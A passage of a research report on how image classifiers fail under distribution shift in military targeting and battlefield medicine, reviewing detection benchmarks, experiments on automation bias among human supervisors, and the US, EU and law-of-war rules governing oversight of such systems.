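Chen and colleagues propose a method that also checks whether an image lies close to training examples of the predicted type. It accepted only 7 percent of the high-confidence unknown aircraft, but it rejected about 70 percent of the known ones. A unit using it at that setting would have to send those rejected images to a person.

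### Benchmarks in medical imaging

Methods that do well on everyday pictures often do badly on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on three classifiers, which identified cells on tissue slides, instruments in surgical videos and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The unfamiliar images included other cancers, other instruments, and brains with strokes or tumors. *TriScore* (2026) reports results for some of the same detectors on small photographs and handwritten digits, with some classes left out of training. The table compares average AUROC.

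| Detector | Photographs and digits (*TriScore*) | Medical images (Gutbrod and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Energy score | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Nearest training examples | 0.85 | 0.72 |

This comparison is rough because the networks and the kinds of unfamiliar image differ, but Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared their results with an ImageNet benchmark. Detectors that used probabilities or raw scores did better on everyday photographs, while those that used internal features did better on medical images. ViM, which combines the two approaches, came closest to working well on both kinds of image, with an AUROC of 0.81 on medical images and 0.72 on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance, which barely detected the dogs, scored 0.79 on the medical images.

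The surgical videos show why probabilities failed to detect unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's average confidence was 79 percent when it labeled a familiar instrument a "grasper" and 94 percent when it gave that label to robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs. A threshold that flagged low confidence would have flagged the familiar instruments first.

One detector reached an average score of 0.96, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this may be misleading. The detector uses the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colors, so it easily detects a different scanner or tissue stain. It performed much worse on a different kind of cell recorded at the same institution with the same scanner. A new kind of wound photographed with a medic's usual camera would pose the same difficulty.

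Even the other scores may be too high, because the researchers tuned the detectors' settings on a separate portion of the same unfamiliar collections. Developers can't do that for an injury nobody has seen yet, because they have no pictures of it. Results on skin images vary widely with the method. The simplest detector scored 0.72 on the unseen conditions in Google's dermatology study, whereas *MARVEL* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.45, slightly worse than chance, for outlier exposure on withheld types of skin lesion.

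### Tests on radar images

No similarly broad comparison of detectors on radar images of vehicles appears to be public. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that results from ordinary photographs will carry over to radar. Radar images are full of speckle and clutter, which make different targets look more alike. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) recommends outlier exposure for radar classifiers, after tests in which detection still left room for improvement.

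Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested a detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles, with heavy random noise added to make the networks less sensitive to the background. Their detector measured an image's distance to the nearest training example, with a threshold that flagged about 1 percent of the noisy simulated images. The table gives the range of results across four networks.

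| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector also flagged every photograph of an everyday object and every image of pure noise. But it flagged many of the simulated images that the networks classified well, and far fewer of the real images on which they made more mistakes. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though this test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs cannot replace measuring accuracy.

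The flags were still better than chance at finding errors. On the real images from similar angles, the most accurate network made 172 mistakes. The detector flagged 432 images, or 32 percent, and caught 96 of those mistakes. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 55. An analyst would have had to check all 432 flagged images to find the 96 mistakes, and the other 76 would have gone unchecked.

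### A rule based on the viewing angle

Shaya proposes, but does not test, a simpler safeguard for radar. The system reads the radar's angle from the image's *metadata*, the information stored with the image about how the sensor recorded it. For each candidate vehicle type, it finds the reference image with the closest angle. If the gap between the two angles is too large, it defers to an analyst. The rule does not require a better network or depend on the network's confidence.

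Someone still has to choose the largest acceptable gap. Accuracy in Shaya's tests had already dropped sharply at 15 degrees, the smallest gap in the dataset, so a safe limit is unknown.

The results also depend heavily on which vehicle types a rule checks. In the earlier test, thirty vehicle types had training images at 60 degrees and ten did not. If 1,000 new images at 60 degrees covered all forty types equally, 250 would show one of the ten, and the network would label about 224 of those as one of the thirty. A rule that checked only the type the network named would find a reference image at exactly 60 degrees and let all 224 through. A rule that checked all forty types would catch them, but it would also send every other image at that angle to an analyst, including about 515 that the network had identified correctly. A unit that knew which vehicles were likely to be in the area could check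 only those, but it might miss an unexpected one.

Metadata can reveal changes in how, when and where a sensor recorded an image, such as a new radar band, a different altitude or a move from day to night. In the Air Force missile test, both the viewing angle and the sensor changed, so a metadata check should have flagged the images before the program answered. A medical system could use metadata to detect a new camera model or a patient outside the age range of its training data.

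Such a check cannot reveal a new type of vehicle, fresh camouflage or an unfamiliar wound, because nothing about the sensor has changed. A check on angle alone would also miss a change of scene. The aircraft's position might reveal that change, but only if the developers recorded where the training images were taken. A system can also encounter something its model has not learned while operating within its approved conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in too few training images for the model to learn it.

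The metadata can also be wrong. Hodge and colleagues also give the example of software that expects a temperature in Celsius and receives one in Fahrenheit. If a radar recorded its angle from the vertical and the reference library used the angle below the horizontal, an image taken at 60 degrees below the horizontal would be recorded as 30 and would appear to match references taken at 30.

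## Experiments on people who supervise a confident but mistaken system

A flag on a doubtful image is useful only if someone acts on it, and many confident errors are never flagged. To correct a confident error, a supervisor must notice that the case is unusual, doubt the system's answer, and have enough time and independent information to find a better one.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

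Both relying too heavily on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their output have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft. Three people died, partly because it was established practice for crews to rely on the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

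### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the share of all cases in which a wrong answer takes effect:

harm = P(system wrong) × P(person accepts, given that it is wrong)

Suppose a person catches 40 percent of a system's errors and accepts the other 60 percent. If the system errs in 5 percent of cases, the person accepts a wrong answer in 3 percent of cases. If the system is used on new terrain and errs in 70 percent of cases, the person accepts a wrong answer in 42 percent, despite being as careful as before. To keep the figure at 3 percent, the person would have to catch about 96 percent of the errors.

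In practice the two parts of the formula affect each other. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who saw a system work well in the desert may therefore have stopped checking it by the time it is used in the mountains. People should accept its outputs less often once they see its mistakes, but a targeting unit may not learn for a long time, if ever, what the object on the screen really was.

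The formula also assumes that a person who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with a right one, and it does not count right answers that people reject.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

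People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance that people would change their answer was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

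These figures combine changes after right and wrong advice, so they don't show how often people accepted an error. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because on average they got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50 percent.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment, who were of similar age and had attended university. Their main test used the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a visual guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of trials, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

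The share of wrong recommendations that became final answers was probably much higher than 8.3 percent. That figure counts only people who changed their answer, and the number of trials suggests that the other 91.7 percent include people who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, then out of 100 wrong recommendations, 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made and about 8 would cause a new one. That makes about 31 wrong final answers. For the public, who were right 52 percent of the time during practice, the total would be about 66.

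The cadets' advantage may come from military training, their greater knowledge of AI or their skill at the task. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The researchers also surveyed the public three years before the cadets, and they say they can't prove that training made the difference.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider the greater trust in tested advisers well placed, which is fair if the testing covered the conditions in which the adviser is used. But people would probably trust a vehicle classifier just as much in snow if it had done well only in desert tests.

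### Advice that people could not check

People deferred much more often in an experiment that gave them no way to check the advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people a rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot, either in the room or on a screen, gave an opinion that disagreed with the participant's at random half the time. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

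When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. These figures imply that people reversed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they could still partly tell the two apart. The initial confidence of those who reversed averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer.

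Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. But the participants didn't know that the advice was random, and they had only a brief memory to compare it with. A person who is unsure and believes an adviser is competent may be right to defer. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a supervisor has no independent information, as when an analyst sees only the label "military".

### Labels on a video

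The results were very different when people could see the scene for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 trainee officers of the Australian Defence Force played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct text label like those vision software produces, some had an incorrect label and some had none.

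The labels did not significantly change the share of correct decisions, either for the 54 people who watched clear footage or for the 27 who watched a darkened, blurred version. That is weak evidence that labels have no effect, especially in the smaller group. The labels were wrong about as often as they were right, and many participants said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. A system that is wrong less often would give people fewer chances to become suspicious.

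The cadets made many mistakes of their own. One set of clips showed a camera with an unusual shape, which the researchers chose because soldiers and AI systems both encounter unfamiliar objects. According to the researchers' statistical model, the cadets had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly in clear footage when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance of correctly holding fire when the person held the camera. In blurred footage, these chances fell to 87 and 20 percent.

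The paper nevertheless concludes that the cadets hesitated to shoot. It reports that with clear footage they made the right decision in 96 percent of cases where they should have held fire and 69 percent of cases where they should have fired. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the camera results. They make more sense if 96 percent of the decisions to hold fire were correct and 69 percent of the decisions to fire were correct, which would mean the cadets were too quick to shoot.

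Most of them also felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones. A human supervisor can evidently be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar object too, and may then overrule a system that has identified it correctly.

### Distrust of military systems

The largest experiment with military personnel found an aversion to targeting software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real decision-support system, software that recommends targets to a person who decides, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarizes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the software,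 especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference.

Shereshevsky concludes that there was no evidence of automation bias in this setting. This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But the study compares advice from software with advice from an officer, and people could trust the software less and still accept most of its errors. Calculating the second part of the formula would require knowing how often people approved wrong recommendations. Without that figure, the effect of the added detail is also hard to judge, because it could make people more willing to approve good and bad targets alike.

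Early press accounts from Gaza described officers taking as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that searches intelligence data for suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues consider those accounts probably incorrect and attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the speed of approval would reflect policy at least as much as any individual's bias, and an experiment on individuals could miss the effect of policy.

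Distrusting a system can also cause errors. In five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people did better with help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90.5 percent accurate, but worse than the system would have done alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct some of its errors. A supervisor can therefore reduce accuracy when the system works well, and part of the reason to keep one is that the system may sometimes work badly.

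### Decisions about injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested trained clinicians under time pressure. Thirty-five providers from six US health systems heard 12 descriptions of injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A countdown ended 30 seconds after each description did. For some cases a screen summarized the patient's information, and for others it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The researchers made 75 percent of the recommendations correct, and told participants only that the system could make mistakes.

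| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation, against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means correct decisions were more likely. Only the second comparison is statistically significant, so the study shows that the recommendations helped compared with no support, but not that they were better than a summary.

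Wrong recommendations led to few additional errors. Participants received a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended with the wrong answer in 34 (48 percent). Without AI support they were wrong about 45 percent of the time, a high rate because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. Most of the 34 errors were made before the recommendation appeared. Only 2 of the 31 participants who had already chosen the right answer switched to the wrong one, while 6 of the 12 who had not yet answered chose wrongly.

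The same reluctance to change limited the benefit of good advice. When a right recommendation contradicted an earlier answer, 15 people corrected themselves and 51 kept their mistake. Accuracy was also not detectably higher after right recommendations than after wrong ones, so it is less certain that the recommendations themselves caused the improvement.

All these patients had familiar kinds of injury, which the clinicians could judge from their own training. The medic's first answer would offer much less protection with a wound that neither the medic nor the system had seen before. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists struggled to tell whether AI predictions were correct and made poor decisions when the predictions were wrong.

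### What a displayed confidence score does

A confidence score can help a supervisor decide where to look. If it is calibrated, low scores mark the answers most in need of checking. After a distribution shift, the same habit can make matters worse. Suppose an operator accepts 95 percent of answers with high confidence and 50 percent of the rest:

| | Wrong answers per 100 cases | With high confidence | With low confidence | Accepted by the operator |
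|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5.9 (59% of errors) |
| Mountains | 70 | 60 | 10 | 62 (89% of errors) |

In this invented example, the system makes seven times as many errors in the mountains as in the other location, but more than ten times as many get past the operator. The operator follows the same rule in both places. The rule works worse in the mountains because the system makes most of its errors there with high confidence.

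Whether real operators behave like this is largely untested. In the two aircraft studies, "high confidence" referred to a description of past testing, and participants saw no confidence scores for individual answers. The Australian labels had no scores either, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding scores in future experiments. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, wants the Army to test how confidence scores, ranked lists and color codes affect soldiers, preferably when they are tired and under pressure.

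Civilian evidence gives some reason for concern. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) compared a display of the AI's confidence with designs that also estimated how likely the person was to be right. In one group of cases where the AI was wrong, people who saw its confidence did significantly worse than people using a design that hid the AI's recommendation when the person was estimated to be more likely to be right. But that design also hid some correct recommendations. It would be less reliable under distribution shift, because it relies on an estimate of the AI's accuracy that may then be far too high.

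Some clinicians find a probability difficult to use. One physician whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed asked about a "medium risk" rating, "is it recommended, or is it not?" A plain recommendation is easier to follow, but it hides any uncertainty the probability expressed.

A machine's agreement can also raise people's confidence in their own answers. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on average after the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. Tiredness may add to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that people searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms as they tired, and that automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert.

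### Remedies

**Showing information without a recommendation** should leave people to form their own view. In the trauma experiment, the summary alone gave no significant improvement, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a useful one. Information about the situation can also help people judge a recommendation. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people worked with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. Extra context made them less likely to agree with it when it was wrong, but they still agreed too often. For a targeting system, useful context might be the original image, a second sensor or the date of a database entry. A summary produced by the same faulty model would not be independent.

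**Asking for the person's judgment first** has better support, at least against wrong advice. The 2 in 31 trauma decisions that changed for the worse are consistent with this, but the participants chose when to answer, so it wasn't a controlled comparison. Earlier studies reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues found that the method can make people less likely to accept AI advice, whether right or wrong, and that users find such systems less useful. The method also requires a point at which the person knows enough to judge, and about half of the first answers in the trauma experiment came before the findings of the physical examination.

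**Training on the system's failures** is plausible but poorly tested. The West Point results are consistent with education helping, but they don't show which part of it helps. The Australian cadets learned from the labels' mistakes, but many then distrusted correct labels too. Ideally, training would teach people when a particular system fails, such as in snow or at steep angles, so that they distrust it only in those conditions.

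**Slowing the decision** has mixed effects. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment in which people saw an AI prediction at the start, and extra time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In another, people answered before they saw the advice, and extra time made them more likely to accept it. Extra time seems to weaken the influence of whichever came first, the advice or the person's own answer. In a third experiment, people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when they saw the advice before making their own decision. None of the participants were experts, and a bleeding patient could die during a delay that would improve a decision about a parked vehicle.

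Explanations are another common proposal, but Mastrianni and colleagues found mixed evidence for them as well. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice in some studies and increased it in others.

Any remedy that only makes people more skeptical will also lead them to reject some good advice. Suppose a remedy reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 40 percent, but also makes people reject an extra 10 percent of right answers. If the system errs in 5 percent of cases, the remedy stops one more error in every 100 cases and discards 9.5 right answers. If the system errs in 70 percent, it stops 14 more errors and discards 3 right answers. Extra checking is therefore much more valuable when conditions have changed and the system errs more often. A metadata check can sometimes detect such a change. The benefit could be lost if alerts are too frequent, since Knocton, Hunter and colleagues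 (2021) warn in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that many false alarms can lower operators' trust in a target-recognition system and their reliance on it.

### How far the experiments apply to real operations

The participants in these experiments mostly faced invented cases and knew that researchers were watching, so they may have checked the system's output more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift. Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on moral decisions in military settings, no participant who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people may not recognize how advice affects their choices.

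Fear of real consequences could make people either more or less willing to follow the system. An officer might hesitate longer before a real strike than before a simulated one. A junior surgeon in the trauma study expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in real life, assuming that its developers had trained it on the best standard.

Most of the experiments also contained far more errors than a well-functioning system would make. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and robot studies and a quarter of the time in the trauma study. Frequent errors can make people wary, so the results may understate how readily they accept a rare error. A high error rate is realistic just after a move to new terrain, but a real operator would arrive there after months of good experience with the system, which a single experimental session can't reproduce.

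*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* comes closer to testing a change of conditions. In the experiment, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with an aid that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Meaningful communication from the aid helped them adjust their trust, while superficially humanlike features did not. But the students could see the fog, and an operator has no such cue when the only change is a vehicle type or a wound that is new to the system.

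Failures to act are less well studied than wrong actions. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure them, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Experiments also tend to test people alone, whereas teams carry out targeting and trauma care. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews with automated checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked to one another less before deciding.

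## What the rules ask of human overseers

A supervisor needs a reason to doubt a confident answer before overruling it. Rules could provide one by requiring tests in changed conditions, a written statement of the conditions in which the system is valid, or a warning when it is operating outside them. Four sets of rules matter most here. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The law of war binds anyone who plans an attack, and its most detailed rules on checking targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets duties for high-risk systems.

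| | Covers decision-support tools | Tests in changed conditions | Stated range of valid conditions | Warning outside that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes, if the environment changes enough | Partly, through approved uses | No, but a weapon must stop or consult its operator if it cannot keep within set limits |
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, through the duties of their users | No specific rule | No | No, but attackers must call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent |
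| FDA device rules | Some | Evidence for the intended use | Yes, in the labeling | No general rule |
| EU AI Act | Many civilian ones, but none that are exclusively military | Resilience to errors in the environment | Yes, in the instructions | No, but overseers must be able to spot anomalies |

None of the four has a general requirement that software flag an input unlike its training data.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

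The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These may include software that identifies possible targets and points them out to the operator, so the directive applies to some decision-support software.

But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The same vehicle classifier could therefore be covered on an armed drone but not on an unarmed one. The directive probably doesn't cover SEI's surveillance system in the snow, and it might not cover the Maven Smart System, which helps staff process targets but doesn't fire weapons. It also wouldn't cover any system that recommends treatment for wounds.

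The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though a person doesn't have to approve every shot. Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated reading that the phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version and has been central to the US position at the UN. The directive determines which weapons need an extra level of review, as an article in Lawfare explains, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

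In that review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, presumably because the operator's choice of target is supposed to be the safeguard. But the operator may be choosing from a list the software produced, and the exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, not on what it can do. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

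### How the directive handles a change of terrain

Several provisions are directly relevant to distribution shift. For both kinds of weapon, the responsible service must test in realistic conditions and monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. Commanders must use each weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing. Before an autonomous weapon passes its final review, officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in its "data inputs", which is close to a definition of covariate shift.

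A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its intended environment or targets differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. It is less clear whether moving an unmodified weapon from the desert to the mountains requires one. The weapon isn't obviously a variant, so the main protection would be the commander's duty to respect the limits of its testing. The directive also doesn't define "substantially". In Shaya's radar tests, a 15-degree change in viewing angle sharply reduced accuracy, though few officials would call that change substantial.

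The directive comes closest to requiring abstention in its rule that a weapon must stop, or get more input from its operator, if it can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints. A clock and a satellite receiver can enforce the limits on time and area. They wouldn't help with the dark civilian car on snow in the invented example, because the car is inside the permitted area and the classifier's output shows no sign of a problem. Operators must also receive "transparent feedback on system status", but the directive doesn't specify that this includes how confident the system is or whether an input is unfamiliar.

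The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver removes the officials' check on data inputs, but not the general testing duties, which are in a different part of the directive. Congress has considered requiring that such waivers be reported, and AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces the provision.

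### The pending revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed on September 3, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks to US service members and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

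The memorandum has a much wider scope than the directive, as it applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including decision support. Such AI must be "robust", meaning that it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is the closest current US policy comes to requiring good performance under distribution shift.

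The definition works as a goal for recognizing a familiar truck in snow, but not for a new type of vehicle, which the system should decline to name. A developer could even read it as a reason to make the system answer in every case. The memorandum sets no test or threshold to settle this, though it ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and a governance policy for national security systems within 90. It also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance.

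### The UN talks

UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a commitment to binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that kill without human control or accountability.

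Accounts differ on how much the agreement achieved. The conference chair, Julien Thöni, described it as a decision to start drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), which also reports that nearly 100 countries had supported negotiating a binding ban. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

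Even a binding treaty might have left out most of the systems discussed so far. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) says the most common definition of an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of it. Software that recommends a target to an officer who then approves the strike doesn't meet that definition, however little the officer checks the recommendation.

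A US-led political declaration from 2023 covers decision support. States that endorse it commit to testing military AI within well-defined uses and to training its users to guard against automation bias, but the declaration isn't legally binding.

### The duty to verify a target

The law of war places its duties on people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat the person as one. A similar presumption protects places normally in civilian use, such as schools. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in July 2023, also tells commanders to presume that people and objects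 are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. An analyst with ten minutes and access to the original image can do more than a gunner under fire, so the law requires more of the analyst. A unit that designs its work to leave 20 seconds per target limits what its members can feasibly check, and the planning itself arguably falls short of the duty.

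The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Suppose software labels a vehicle military with 98 percent confidence. That figure is good evidence if it comes from tests in similar terrain. But if the tests were in the desert and the vehicle is in the mountains, an officer who knows this should still be in doubt and look for other information, while an officer who doesn't know may reasonably feel no doubt. A written statement of where the system is valid could therefore change what the law requires of its user, but the protocol does not require the developer to write one.

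### Medical software in the United States and Europe

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images, and health professionals must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Software that classifies wound photographs fails the first condition and counts as a device. A language model that works from a clinician's written notes might qualify.

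The FDA's 2022 guidance adds that software for time-critical decisions generally doesn't qualify, since the professional may not have time to review its reasoning. The agency loosened parts of this guidance in January 2026. The experiments on supervisors also suggest that a person who can't check a recommendation is a poor safeguard against a wrong one.

The maker of a device must state its intended use and provide evidence that it is safe and effective for that use. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends test data that represent the intended patients and plans to monitor performance after release. Each device therefore has, in effect, a stated range, but that range mainly limits what the manufacturer may claim. The FDA doesn't generally regulate how doctors practice medicine, so a clinician may use a cleared device on a patient outside its intended use, and the device isn't required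 to give a warning. These rules also apply to military medicine, as the FDA's clearance of the Army's APPRAISE-HRI shows.

The EU AI Act is more explicit about the overseer. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, detect unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 15 requires the systems to be appropriately accurate and as resilient as possible to errors or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions and describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them.

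Those instructions could include the warning "not tested on blast injuries", which would be very useful to a clinician, but they can't list an injury that nobody foresaw. The Act requires that a person be *able* to detect unexpected performance, but a confident wrong label looks the same on a screen as a confident right one. A developer could reasonably meet the requirement with an OOD detector, but the Act doesn't require one.

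The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It would cover a wound classifier sold to civilian hospitals but not a version built only for army medics. The Act's duties for high-risk AI in medical devices are not yet in force. The Act set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

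### Proposals for limits and testing

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025), by Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, deals specifically with decision support. It recommends that armed forces set a clear scope for each system and train its users to understand where it is likely to fail. This would fill much of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves, since a scope can apply to software whether or not it is attached to a weapon.

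The US National Academies report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. It recommended putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing and continuing to test throughout a system's life, because a model or its surroundings can change after the system is deployed. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also calls for repeated evaluation across complex environments.

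The two proposals depend on each other, since a scope is only as reliable as the tests behind it. But testing is expensive. Five terrains, four seasons, four viewing angles and forty vehicle types make 3,200 combinations, and 50 labeled images of each would total 160,000. Most programs will have to choose between a narrow scope they have tested well and a wide one that is mostly untested. Neither report offers a way to test on a vehicle that an opponent has kept hidden.

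### Which uses to permit

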